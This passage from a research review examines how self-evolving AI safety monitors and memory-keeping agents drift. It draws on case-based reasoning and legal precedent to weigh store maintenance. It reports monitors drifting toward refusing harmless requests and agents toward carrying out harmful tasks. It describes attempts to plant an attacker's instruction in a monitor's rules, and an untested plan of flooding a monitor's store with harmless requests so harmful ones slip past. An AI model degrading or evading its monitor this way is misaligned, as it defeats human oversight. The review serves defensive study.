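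Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the change comes from the memory or from the incoming work. On the Enron email archive, violations increased over time even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the memory's effect, they saved copies of it as it grew and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it learn from them. The share of requests on which memory caused a violation, such as leaking another patient's details, generally rose with the amount stored. It reached 30% to 50% in systems that searched their whole history, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in one that kept only recent material. These figures overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot.

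They also shuffled the order in which the memory received its material. The upward trend mostly remained, although it weakened considerably for one system that organises its memory as a tree. The content of an agent's memory therefore mattered more than the order in which it arrived, unlike in the harm-scale example. This may be because each verdict in that example becomes a label that directly decides the next one, while an office assistant's memory consists largely of facts from correspondence. Choi and colleagues averaged their results over random orders, so their published figures do not show how much order matters for Membrane.

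### Raw records or distilled rules?

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* for keeping raw records of what happened and discarding the lessons drawn from them. They are concerned about what they call error reproduction. A faulty rule influences what an agent does, and the record of that action goes into the store. The system later derives the same faulty rule from the record, even if the original rule has been deleted.

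Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only the records and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar records, decides whether to write guidance from them, and discards any guidance afterwards. The researchers tested it on household, shopping and science tasks with three models. On average across the nine combinations, agents succeeded on 59.9% of tasks with temporary guidance, 53.5% with raw records alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both records and lessons.

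A closer comparison gave the agent guidance in both conditions but varied whether it stored the guidance for later. Agents did better in all four settings when they discarded it, by 28 percentage points in one and by 3 to 12 in the others. This is good evidence that storing the lessons hurt these agents, but not that error reproduction was the reason. Wang and colleagues found that in most of six settings, lessons were more likely to be associated with failure if they drew on an earlier lesson that was also associated with failure. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since they tend to involve the same lessons and agents tend to fail them more often regardless of what the lessons contain.

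Some of their other results favour rules. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with none and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct rules helped much more than incorrect ones hurt, at least over a single attempt. Having GPT-5.5 check new rules before storing them also raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

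The evidence from safety systems favours distillation more clearly. In SED, organised rules let through fewer than half as many attacks as raw records did, and Membrane's descriptions of attacks also worked far better than past requests stored with the guard's verdicts. This may be because attackers change their wording, so a rule about the method matches more variants than a record of one attempt. Distilling records into rules can also remove dangerous text. Noor and Jiang tried to get an attacker's instruction preserved inside one of SED's rules, but the synthesiser described the attack instead of copying it. A raw record would have kept the instruction and shown it to the model again.

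These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent completed, while the comparisons in SED and Membrane mainly measured how many attacks got through. A rule that is too broad stops more attacks but lets the agent complete fewer tasks. Temporary guidance might give a monitor some of the benefits of both, since a bad generalisation would affect only one verdict, but nobody has tested it on a monitor. It would add a model call to some verdicts, and reviewers would have no fixed set of rules to inspect. Errors could still spread through the records, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

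### Does drift follow what the store keeps?

Monitors have mostly drifted towards blocking and task agents towards doing what they are asked. The likeliest explanation is that they store different things.

| What the system adds to its store | Source | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from harmful runs | Noor and Jiang | Refuses more harmless tasks |
| Paired conditions for blocking and permitting | Choi and colleagues | Stops more attacks and refuses more harmless requests |
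| Successful harmless tasks | Zhao and colleagues | Carries out more harmful tasks |
| Strategies from ordinary coding | Shao and colleagues | Refuses fewer harmful requests |

Comparisons between such different systems prove little by themselves. Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which the same agents kept learning from harmless tasks but also stored experience from 50 harmful ones. One version stored only refusals, another only harmful tasks that the agent had completed, and a third stored both. The direction of drift followed what the agent stored. With completed harmful tasks in the store, GPT-4o became steadily less safe on web tasks. With refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

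The mixed store, which contained both refusals and completed harmful tasks, is the most informative for monitors. It also held down attack success and reduced the number of harmless tasks completed. The refusals therefore seem to have had more influence than the completions, since equal influences should have roughly cancelled out. Membrane shows a similar imbalance, since its false refusals rose despite its paired entries. Class-RAG's accuracy improved as its operators added labelled examples of both kinds, so larger stores do not always involve this trade-off. But those labels came from a dataset, not the monitor's own experience, and the published averages do not separate false refusals from missed harm.

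## What has case-based reasoning learned about keeping a growing store sound?

Case-based reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn from stored cases, dates from the early 1980s. In the 1990s, its researchers worked out rules for which cases a growing store should keep. Those rules assume that someone eventually finds out whether an answer was right, but the operator of a safety monitor often does not.

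### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

A case-based program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, compare this to a doctor who remembers treating a patient with similar symptoms two weeks earlier and uses the same diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
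2. Reuse the old solution, with changes where the problems differ.
3. Revise the proposed solution by trying it out or asking a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

SED and Membrane follow roughly the same cycle, but their revision step is weaker. A doctor can usually see whether the patient recovers, whereas a monitor that allows a request seldom receives evidence of what the user did with the answer, so it has to rely on a language model's judgment.

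A case-based system can retain an experience without adding a case. PROTOS, an early program that sorted cases into categories, could discard a new case that differed only slightly from a stored one, or merge the two.

### When more cases make a system worse

Some programs slowed down as they learned, although early researchers had expected more knowledge to make them better. This is called the utility problem, and it arises when searching for knowledge takes more time than the knowledge saves. In a case-based program, each new case makes the search a little longer.

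One remedy, from the machine-learning researcher Steven Minton, was to score every stored item and delete those with a negative score:

Utility = (number of uses × average time saved per use) − time spent on matching

For example, an item that saves two seconds per use and adds a total of five seconds of matching time scores 15 if the program uses it ten times, but −1 if the program uses it twice.

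Search time matters less for a monitor, because comparing a request with thousands of embeddings is fast. Room in the prompt is more limited. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational agent that had 675 entries in memory but retrieved only five at a time. In about 6% of attempts, agents that never deleted anything retried an approach that had already failed. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 58% as conversations went past 100 turns, though some of that fall may be because questions about long conversations are harder to answer.

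Pruning does not always help much. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests a system that speeds up agents by predicting their next action from stored episodes. Filtering out duplicates and giving less weight to unhelpful episodes raised accuracy on household tasks only from 40.0% to 40.4%. The researchers think duplicates mattered little because their stores held hundreds of episodes rather than thousands. If so, duplicates would also matter little in Membrane, which is limited to 200 entries, but might matter more in Class-RAG, which has 7,050.

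### Which cases can a store afford to lose?

Deleting cases to gain speed can damage a program's competence, the range of problems it can solve. Smyth and Keane (1995) pointed out in *Remembering to Forget* that a purely case-based program can solve problems only by using its stored cases, so if it deletes the only case suited to a kind of problem, it can no longer solve that kind.

They described competence with two sets. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that it can solve, and the reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list every future problem, they used the stored cases themselves as a sample. For a case *c* in a store *C*:

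Coverage(*c*) = all cases in *C* that *c* can solve

Reachable(*c*) = all cases in *C* that can solve *c*

Suppose a monitor's store has six entries, each describing a request it should block. One entry covers another if the monitor, using only the first entry, would correctly block the request described in the second.

| Entry | Request | Covers | Reachable from | Class | Uses last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
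| A | Forge a supplier's invoice | A, B, C | A | Pivotal | 40 |
| B | Forge an invoice for office chairs | B | A, B | Auxiliary | 25 |
| C | Write a scam email with a forged invoice | C, D | A, C | Spanning | 12 |
| D | Write a scam email from a bank demanding payment | D, E | C, D, E | Support | 60 |
| E | Write a scam email from a tax office | D, E | D, E | Support | 55 |
| F | Grow a dangerous pathogen | F | F | Pivotal | 0 |

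Smyth and Keane call a case pivotal if no other case can solve it. A and F are pivotal, so deleting either one leaves a gap in coverage. B is auxiliary because A covers everything B does and more. C is a spanning case, which links two areas that other cases already cover. D and E form a support group with identical coverage, so deleting one loses no coverage, but deleting both does.

Their policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort. Here it would delete B, then D, then C. It deletes D before E because more entries can replace D. The three remaining entries, A, E and F, still cover all six requests.

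Smyth and Keane tested the policy on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems, and it could keep at most 75 as it learned. With footprint deletion, it could still solve all the problems at the end. Deleting cases at random reduced competence to 86% of its original level. Deleting those with the lowest utility was worse, reducing it to 80%.

Later results were less clear-cut. *Adaptation-Guided Case Base Maintenance* (Jalali and Leake, 2014) compared several policies on four data sets, including car prices and house values. Random deletion generally did worst, but when the store was very small, a coverage-based policy did worst on three of the four. When the store kept nearly all its cases, the choice of policy hardly mattered. The coverage-based policies may have been at a disadvantage because Jalali and Leake had to adapt them from classification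 to predicting numbers.

### The entry that nobody has used

Deleting by Minton's score would remove F first, because F has never been used, so it has saved nothing and still takes time to match. But F is the only entry that covers the most serious harm in the store. Serious harms are often rare, so a real monitor that deletes its least-used entries could easily lose an entry like F.

Some current agents delete records based on how often they use them. Xiong and colleagues recommend deleting records that the agent has seldom retrieved recently. This may work well when all mistakes are about equally harmful. But in a monitor, a record may go unretrieved only because nobody has yet made the kind of request it covers.

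Footprint deletion would protect F for longer, but not indefinitely. If the store had room for only two entries, it would have to drop one of A, E and F. Smyth and Keane suggest dropping the pivotal case with the least coverage or, in a combined version of their policy, the one with the lowest utility. On the original six requests, both rules would drop F, because neither accounts for how serious a harm is.

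Their policy also depends on the stored cases resembling future problems, and they acknowledge that it works less well otherwise. Leake and Wilson (2000) likewise argue in *Remembering Why to Remember* that competence can be a poor guide to performance when some kinds of problem are much more common than others. A monitor's store is unlikely to be a fair sample of future problems. SED's contains only harmful runs, and attackers have a reason to look for requests that the store does not cover.

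### Choosing what to add

An operator can also build a small store from the start instead of cutting down a large one. *Remembering to Add* (Zhu and Yang, 1999) presents a policy for choosing which cases to add, and proves a limit on how far the resulting store's coverage can fall short of the best possible store's.

A standard theorem about covering problems shows how such a guarantee can work. If each step adds the entry that covers the most cases still uncovered, the chosen entries cover at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many cases as the best possible set of the same size. In the example, the first choice is A, which covers three requests, followed by D or E, which adds two more, and then F, which adds one.

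An operator who stopped at two entries would again leave out F. But the theorem also holds when cases have different weights. If the operator counts the pathogen request as ten ordinary ones, F becomes the first entry to add. The guarantee then applies to the weighted total, though only for the requests on the operator's list. The guarantee also assumes that adding an entry never makes the monitor worse at a case it already handles, which may not be true of a language model.

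### ECUE and a year of changing spam

The early system most similar to a store-based safety monitor was probably ECUE (Email Classification Using Examples), a spam filter. Delany and colleagues designed it to learn from new emails as spammers kept changing their messages to get past it (*A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, 2005). "Concept drift" here means a change in the spam and legitimate mail, not in the filter's verdicts.

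ECUE describes each email by a set of features, such as whether it contains particular words, and compares it with the three most similar stored emails. It can follow the majority or block an email only if all three are spam. Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) tested both rules in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, using four collections of 1,000 emails, half of them spam. Requiring a unanimous vote cut the share of legitimate emails blocked from 5.8% to 2.0%, but raised the overall error rate from 4.4% to 5.5%. These figures imply that the share of spam missed rose from about 3% to 9%.

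That is a reasonable trade for email, where losing a real message is usually worse than seeing an advertisement. For a safety monitor, it would depend on the harm. Missing three times as many requests might be acceptable for mild insults but would not be for pathogens.

ECUE's designers maintained its store in three ways. Before the filter was used, they removed stored emails that caused others to be misclassified. The more common method is to remove emails that are themselves misclassified, but this can delete a correctly labelled example of an unusual kind of spam just because the emails most similar to it are legitimate. Once the filter was in use, it added each day's misclassified emails to the store. It also reselected its features every month, because a new word in spam can't affect similarity until it is one of the features.

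ECUE's store stayed fairly small because it added only the emails it misclassified. Each of the two test archives held 10,000 emails from a single year, and the first 1,000 supplied the initial store. Judging by the error rates, ECUE added roughly 300 to 720 of the remaining 9,000 emails in one archive and 450 to 650 in the other. The update procedure had no deletion step, so the store would have kept growing.

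Storing only mistakes raises the share of wrong labels in the store. Suppose a filter is right about 950 of 1,000 emails, and the person checking it gets 1% of the labels wrong. About 10 of the filter's correct verdicts will then look like mistakes and enter the store with the wrong label, alongside about 50 genuine mistakes. Wrong labels will make up about a sixth of the new entries, compared with 1% of all the labels. Jalali and Leake describe an older method, IB3, that handles such noise by keeping an example only once it has a significantly good record.

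The table shows ECUE's performance over the year, in percent. The sliding window replaced the whole store every month with 500 recent spam emails and 500 recent legitimate ones. The group of filters combined case-based filters from different periods and dropped those that did badly on recent mail.

| Method | Archive 1: legitimate mail blocked | Archive 1: spam missed | Archive 2: legitimate mail blocked | Archive 2: spam missed |
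|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECUE, majority vote | 8.0 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| ECUE, unanimous vote | 2.2 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| Group of filters | 12.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Sliding window | 24.7 | 2.2 | 18.5 | 9.2 |

On the second archive, Delany and colleagues also ran ECUE without updating its initial store, and found that it kept up with the changes better with updates. The sliding window's average of the two error rates was more than twice that of ECUE with a majority vote, which suggests that old examples were still useful. But ECUE also updated daily and chose its examples differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deleting by age. ECUE's advantage over the group of filters was not statistically significant under majority voting.

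ECUE shows that a store of examples can keep up with opponents who try to evade it. It provides little evidence about poisoning, because the spammers controlled the content of their emails but not the labels the researchers gave them.

### What changes when a language model reads the store?

A language model can judge a request without any entries, as Membrane's guard did when it had no store, so losing a pivotal entry harms it less than it would harm a purely case-based program. An entry is most valuable when it corrects a mistake the model would otherwise make, and an operator could measure this by comparing the model's verdicts with and without the entry.

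Entries can also do harm, which Smyth and Keane's definition of coverage doesn't account for. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed an entry in its memory, usually a wrong one. The paper's system links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the run behind it, so the agent can check the evidence. This system reduced the share of previously solved tasks that the agent failed from 6.5% to 4.5%.

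Another difference is that language models can rewrite entries, because the entries are free text. A case in Smyth and Keane's store stayed the same until the program deleted it, but SED's organiser and Membrane's planner can change existing entries. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested how rewriting affected an agent that used GPT-5.4 to solve a series of abstract puzzles.

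| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Added, deleted and rewrote entries | 43.2 |
| Only added entries | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted entries | 64.0 |
| Only added entries, without seeing earlier ones while writing | 70.0 |

Letting the agent rewrite entries in its memory, as well as add and delete them, lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to small errors that accumulate because each update builds on earlier ones. They also forced the agent to update its memory at every step, which probably made the problem worse than it would be in a monitor that can skip an update. Still, the result supports the older practice of keeping cases intact and choosing which ones to add or delete.

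Similarity is harder to inspect as well. ECUE's designers could list the features that made two emails similar, but an embedding model learns how to measure similarity, and replacing that model can change every entry's neighbours at once. Calculating coverage also takes a lot of computation. Testing every entry in Class-RAG's store against every other would take nearly 50 million verdicts, compared with about 40,000 for Membrane's 200 entries. Even then, the test would miss effects that appear only when the model reads several entries together.

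Some agents learn which cases to retrieve. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built a research agent on the case-based reasoning cycle, and expressed its behaviour as a sum over all the cases in its store:

Chance of an action = sum of (chance of retrieving a case × chance of the action after reading it)

The language model stays fixed, so learning changes only which cases the agent retrieves. It becomes more likely to choose those that led to good results in similar situations. This case memory raised its scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues criticise other systems for adding cases without selection, but *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) points out that their own system also keeps every case. Keeping a useless case does less harm if the agent has learned not to retrieve it.

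The same method would be difficult to use in a monitor because it depends on knowing which results were good. Memento's benchmarks have answer keys, ECUE's emails all had known correct labels, and Choi and colleagues knew the correct labels for the requests in Membrane's warm-up. In ordinary use, people may well complain when a monitor refuses a harmless request, but those who get a harmful request past it have no reason to report it. An operator who relied on users' reports would therefore hear mostly about false refusals.

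## What does legal precedent show about judgments built on earlier judgments?

Judges also seldom have a set of known correct answers to check their decisions against. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, much of the law consists of past decisions, and judges settle new disputes by comparing them with old ones. They have done this for centuries, and the law has sometimes changed a great deal without anyone tampering with the record.

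### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law that has authority over later cases. Most cases don't create one, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Courts below the one that set a precedent must follow it even if they think it is wrong. Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions.

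A precedent binds a later court only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter. Suppose a trustee, who looks after property on someone else's behalf, wrongly gives it away. A court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back. In a later case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The later court can distinguish the precedent, which means accepting the earlier ruling but treating the loan as a relevant difference. It then makes a narrower ruling that lets this recipient keep the property. The narrower ruling must include all the facts on which the earlier one relied and still give the same result in the earlier case.

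Overruling is more drastic. A court with enough authority declares the earlier decision wrong, and the decision stops binding anyone. To overrule itself, an appeal court usually has to find its earlier decision clearly wrong, not merely disagree with it.

Judges also have to work out how broadly a ruling applies. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, any article for human use, or anything that could cause injury if carelessly made. SED's synthesiser also has to set how broad a rule is when it writes one from a single bad addition to a Slack channel. A later court can read the whole judgment, and the reasoning usually favours one level of generality. The short diagnosis that SED's judge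 attaches to a harmful run gives much less guidance.

### From mislabelled poison to a car wheel

For much of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer whose careless work injured someone was generally liable only to its own customer. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court made an exception. Winchester's business had sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as dandelion extract, a mild medicine. Mary Ann Thomas fell seriously ill after taking some. It had come from a druggist, so she had no contract with Winchester. The court held Winchester liable anyway because a mislabelled poison puts lives in imminent danger. It gave a badly built wagon as an example of a product whose maker would not be liable to a stranger.

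Later cases in the same court tested how far the exception went.

| Year | Case | Product | Manufacturer or builder liable to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | *Thomas v. Winchester* | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| 1870 | *Loop v. Litchfield* | Flywheel for a saw | No |
| 1873 | *Losee v. Clute* | Steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | *Devlin v. Smith* | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1909 | *Statler v. Ray* | Coffee urn | Yes |
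| 1916 | *MacPherson v. Buick* | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

In the last of these cases, a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw Donald MacPherson from a Buick he had bought from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the exception covered any product likely to endanger life if carelessly made, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. The exception, which had once excluded wagons, now covered cars and had in practice become the general rule, although the court had never overruled *Thomas*.

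The legal scholar Edward Levi used these cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) to argue that judges change a rule as they apply it. In Levi's account, courts first compare cases until they find a phrase for what the cases have in common, such as "imminently dangerous". For a while they use that phrase to classify new objects, deciding that it covers a scaffold but not a flywheel. Eventually the phrase no longer explains the results, because it groups a coffee urn with poison when the urn has much more in common with a boiler. A court then replaces the phrase with a broader principle.

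A monitor's categories could change in the same way. If each new entry only has to resemble one already in the store, the hundredth may be very unlike the first. Comparing each verdict with its nearest precedents would not reveal the change, because each differs only slightly from those precedents. But most lawyers regard *MacPherson* as an improvement, so change is not necessarily a fault. Someone has to judge whether the resulting categories are good ones.

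In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, examined how one decision can make a later one more likely even when supporters of the first would have opposed the second. Some of the mechanisms don't require binding precedent. People may take an existing rule as evidence of what is right, so accepting one exception changes how they view the next. They also pay little attention to small changes, so several small steps can meet less resistance than one large step. Both mechanisms could plausibly affect a monitor, since a language model may treat a stored verdict as evidence and a reviewer may compare each new entry only with the one before. Volokh does not estimate how often slippery slopes occur.

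### A formal model of precedent

The philosopher Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent records a decision about which reasons outweighed others, rather than laying down a rule as a statute does, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into the reason model, which he developed with Trevor Bench-Capon.

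In the reason model, every case has a set of factors, each of which favours one side. The court picks a winner and gives a reason, which is a set of factors present in the case that favour the winner. The decision then ranks reasons as follows:

*V* > *U* if *V* favours the winner and includes the court's reason, and *U* consists of opposing factors present in the case.

Two cases conflict if one ranks *V* above *U* and the other ranks *U* above *V*. If the existing cases are consistent, a court may make any decision that doesn't conflict with them.

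In the trust example, breach of trust (*B*) and the fact that the property was a gift (*G*) favour the beneficiary, the person for whom the trustee held the property. Good faith (*F*) and the loan (*L*) favour the recipient. The first case has *B*, *G* and *F*, and the court decides for the beneficiary because of *B* and *G*. The decision establishes that {*B*, *G*} > {*F*}.

The second case has all four factors, which leaves the court several options:

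| Decision in the second case | Ranking it creates | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| For the recipient, because of *F* | {*F*} > {*B*, *G*} | No, it reverses the first case |
| For the recipient, because of *F* and *L* | {*F*, *L*} > {*B*, *G*} | Yes |
| For the beneficiary, because of *B* and *G* | {*B*, *G*} > {*F*, *L*} | Yes |

The new factor lets the court reach a different outcome but does not force it to. Even following the precedent changes the law. If the court decides for the beneficiary, {*B*, *G*} outranks {*F*, *L*} from then on, and no later court can use the loan to distinguish the first case. Horty and Bench-Capon had noticed this effect, and *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) adds that following a precedent can settle an open question but cannot reverse the outcome of a case that earlier decisions had settled.

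Outcomes can depend on the order in which cases are decided, even if each decision is consistent with earlier ones. Suppose there are no precedents yet, and two judges follow their own views unless a precedent stops them. The judge in the case without a loan thinks good faith is enough for the recipient to win. The judge in the case with a loan thinks nothing should excuse keeping a gift made in breach of trust.

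| Which case comes first | Winner without a loan | Winner with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| The case without a loan | Recipient, by choice | Recipient, by precedent |
| The case with a loan | Beneficiary, by precedent | Beneficiary, by choice |

If the case without a loan comes first, the court ranks good faith above breach and gift together. The recipient with a loan has an even stronger case, so he must win too. If the case with a loan comes first, the court ranks breach and gift above good faith and the loan together, so a recipient with only good faith must lose. The same judges with the same views produce opposite law depending on the order of the cases, just as order affected the moving boundary on the harm scale. Neither series of rulings contradicts itself, so a program that checked a monitor's store for contradictions would pass both.

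### When the precedents already conflict

Real precedents often contradict one another. Under the result model, a simpler approach that leaves out the court's reasons, a new case must come out like an old one if it is at least as strong for the side that won. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two earlier decisions that conflict under this rule. The plaintiff won the first, but the defendant won the second although its facts were more favourable to the plaintiff. The first decision then requires a third case to go to the plaintiff, while the second requires it to go to the defendant.

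The original reason model has a similar difficulty because it assumes that the precedents start out consistent. If a court had to restore full consistency with every new decision, one old contradiction would rule out every outcome in every case. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that courts need only avoid adding new contradictions, and proves that this always leaves at least one permitted decision.

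In the trust example, suppose one court ranked *B* above *F*, so that a case with only those two factors had to go to the beneficiary. Another court then overlooks that decision and ranks *F* above *B*. Under this rule, the next court to see a case with only *B* and *F* may decide it either way, because the earlier decisions now conflict. The bad decision has reopened a settled question but hasn't reversed the answer. If no earlier decision had covered the question, the bad decision alone could have determined the answer. This is consistent with the evidence from poisoned retrieval, where correct material on the same subject gave the most protection.

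Canavotto's rule treats the bad decision and the good one equally. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses the rank of the courts and the order of the decisions to choose between them. If a court ignored a binding decision from a higher court, later courts can discard the lower court's decision. Most monitors could not apply this rule because their entries have no rank.

In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025) measured the effect of contradictions in 201 American decisions about whether police had enough suspicion to keep holding a motorist in a drug search. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the cases and predicted the outcomes from the rest. A strict method, which made a prediction only if all the applicable precedents agreed, made one for 69% of the test cases. A method that weighed conflicting precedents made a prediction for 86%. The figures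 imply that precedents conflicted in about 17% of test cases and none applied in the other 14%.

Their weighted method gives a precedent more influence if other cases have tended to come out the way it implies. In one case, two weak precedents outvoted a strong one, and only the weighted method reached the right answer. Overall, though, it scored barely higher than a simple majority vote, 0.754 against 0.751 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both outcomes equal weight. It also learns the weights from cases with known outcomes. In a monitor, those outcomes might be the monitor's own verdicts, and a stored example that had often misled it would then look reliable.

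### Does case law improve as it grows?

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, give a hopeful answer based on a mathematical model. In their model, judges have policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish precedents. Suppose the first case makes an owner liable whenever an aggressive dog bites someone. A judge who sympathises with owners distinguishes the next case because the victim provoked the dog. Bias may have motivated the decision, but the rule now includes a relevant fact. Biased judges still move the law away from the best rule, but the added information improves the law on average.

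Their companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), gives a less hopeful account of overruling. A judge who overrules a precedent replaces the old rule and loses the information in it. In the model, the resulting rules are unstable and rarely become efficient (that is, produce the greatest total benefit for the people they affect).

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, examined whether a real legal rule became stable over time. The economic loss rule generally prevents people from suing for negligence when someone's carelessness has cost them only money. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, but may have a claim under the contract. If the rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue for negligence.

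The researchers read all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeal courts applied this rule to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Courts made an exception in 171 of them (37%). Of these exceptions, 114 were ones that most states accept, such as fraud. The other 57 were idiosyncratic, meaning other courts had rejected them in similar cases.

Exceptions became rarer until the early 1990s and then more common again. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. But the evidence for the late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions is borderline. Its *t*-statistic, which measures how far a trend stands out from chance, is 1.83, just short of the usual standard of about 2. It is 2.01 in a broader count that also includes cases where a court accepted such an exception but found that it did not fit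 the facts.

The differences between states are more convincing. New York courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California courts in 53%. Colorado courts held that builders owe property owners a duty of care apart from any contract, while courts in neighbouring Utah rejected this in a similar case. Over time, exceptions became less common in California and more common in Florida. The researchers could not explain the differences by region, economic growth, how states choose judges or the judges' politics.

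State courts do not bind one another, so the states are somewhat like copies of one monitor with separate stores of examples. They dealt with similar disputes under much the same rule but ended up with different law. Operators who keep a separate store for each product may find that their monitors diverge in the same way. Experience helped, since courts used idiosyncratic exceptions less often after a state's first ten cases.

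These findings count against the idea that precedent leads courts to a single best rule. They are weaker evidence against Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, which predicts that the law improves on average but not that it becomes fully efficient. Niblett and colleagues accept that details missing from their data might justify some of the differences, but they doubt it, partly because judges dissented in 19% of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9% of those with widely accepted ones.

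### Who chooses the cases?

As courts accepted the economic loss rule, plaintiffs made fewer claims of negligence and more claims of fraud, which the rule does not block. The people who bring cases, as well as the judges who decide them, therefore influence the law. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why some of these people have much more influence than others. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who have many similar cases. A repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough resources to pursue its long-term interests.

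A person with one injury claim cares about the money. A repeat player can also "play for rules", in Galanter's phrase. It quietly settles cases that might set a bad precedent, even if that means paying more than necessary, and takes cases likely to set a good one to judgment.

Suppose an insurer has 100 disputes over the same clause in its policies. In 30 of them, the facts make the clause look unfair, so the insurer settles. It fights the other 70 and wins them all. Every published decision is correct, but the cases that might have led a judge to limit the clause are missing. The next customer with an unfair result will find 70 precedents for the insurer and none against it.

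Later research supports the claim that repeat players do better. According to Farole's *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999), governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. This pattern does not show how much of the advantage comes from selecting cases, because wealthier parties can also afford better lawyers.

A monitor's users could have a similar effect if its store keeps both safe and unsafe cases. Someone with an ordinary account can send many harmless requests on one sensitive subject and fill that part of the store with entries correctly labelled safe. A harmful request on the same subject would then have mostly safe neighbours, and the provenance records would contain nothing false. Nobody has tested this on a safety monitor. It should not work on SED, which discards harmless runs, and should work less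 well on Class-RAG, which always retrieves as many unsafe examples as safe ones. Operators can also distort a store unintentionally if they write up only the incidents that cause complaints.

### What courts have that a store lacks

The comparison with courts is closest for problems of order, selection and breadth, because these arise whenever earlier verdicts guide later ones. It is weaker for how mistakes are discovered.

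A court must follow a binding precedent or explain why the new case is different. Membrane's entries are advisory, so its guard can ignore one without giving a reason. This limits the harm a bad entry can do, but a good entry doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. A monitor also uses only the few entries it retrieves, so its verdict can be consistent with all of them and still contradict others in the store.

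Judges publish the reasons for their decisions, which lets later judges see where an argument went wrong. A language model wrote the reasoning in AgentAuditor's store after receiving the correct label. That reasoning is a possible justification for the label, but the person who chose the label may have had quite different reasons. The reason model of precedent would be hard to apply to such entries because its rankings depend on the reason the court actually relied on.

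Courts also hear both sides. In the trust dispute, the recipient's lawyer has a strong incentive to find any fact that distinguishes the case from the precedent. When a monitor considers blocking a request, nobody argues for the user. Membrane's harmless counterparts partly fill this role, but they were written without knowledge of the user's circumstances.

The legal system also ranks its authorities, and trial court rulings do not bind other courts. Most monitors give a new reviewer's hasty label the same standing as a carefully debated decision, and rank the two by their similarity to the request. A self-evolving monitor may also turn an ordinary factual dispute into an entry that guides later verdicts, whereas a court would decide such a case without setting a precedent.

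Finally, a court can openly overrule a mistaken decision, so lawyers know not to rely on it. Membrane can change or delete an entry, but only if its planner detects a problem, and people refused under the old entry cannot appeal. Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete its overbroad rule. Courts are often slow to correct themselves too, but they also make precedents slowly. New York's highest court took 64 years to extend its rule from poison to cars, which gave lawyers and other judges time to criticise each step. SED can write three new rules after one run and apply them to the next request.

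## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

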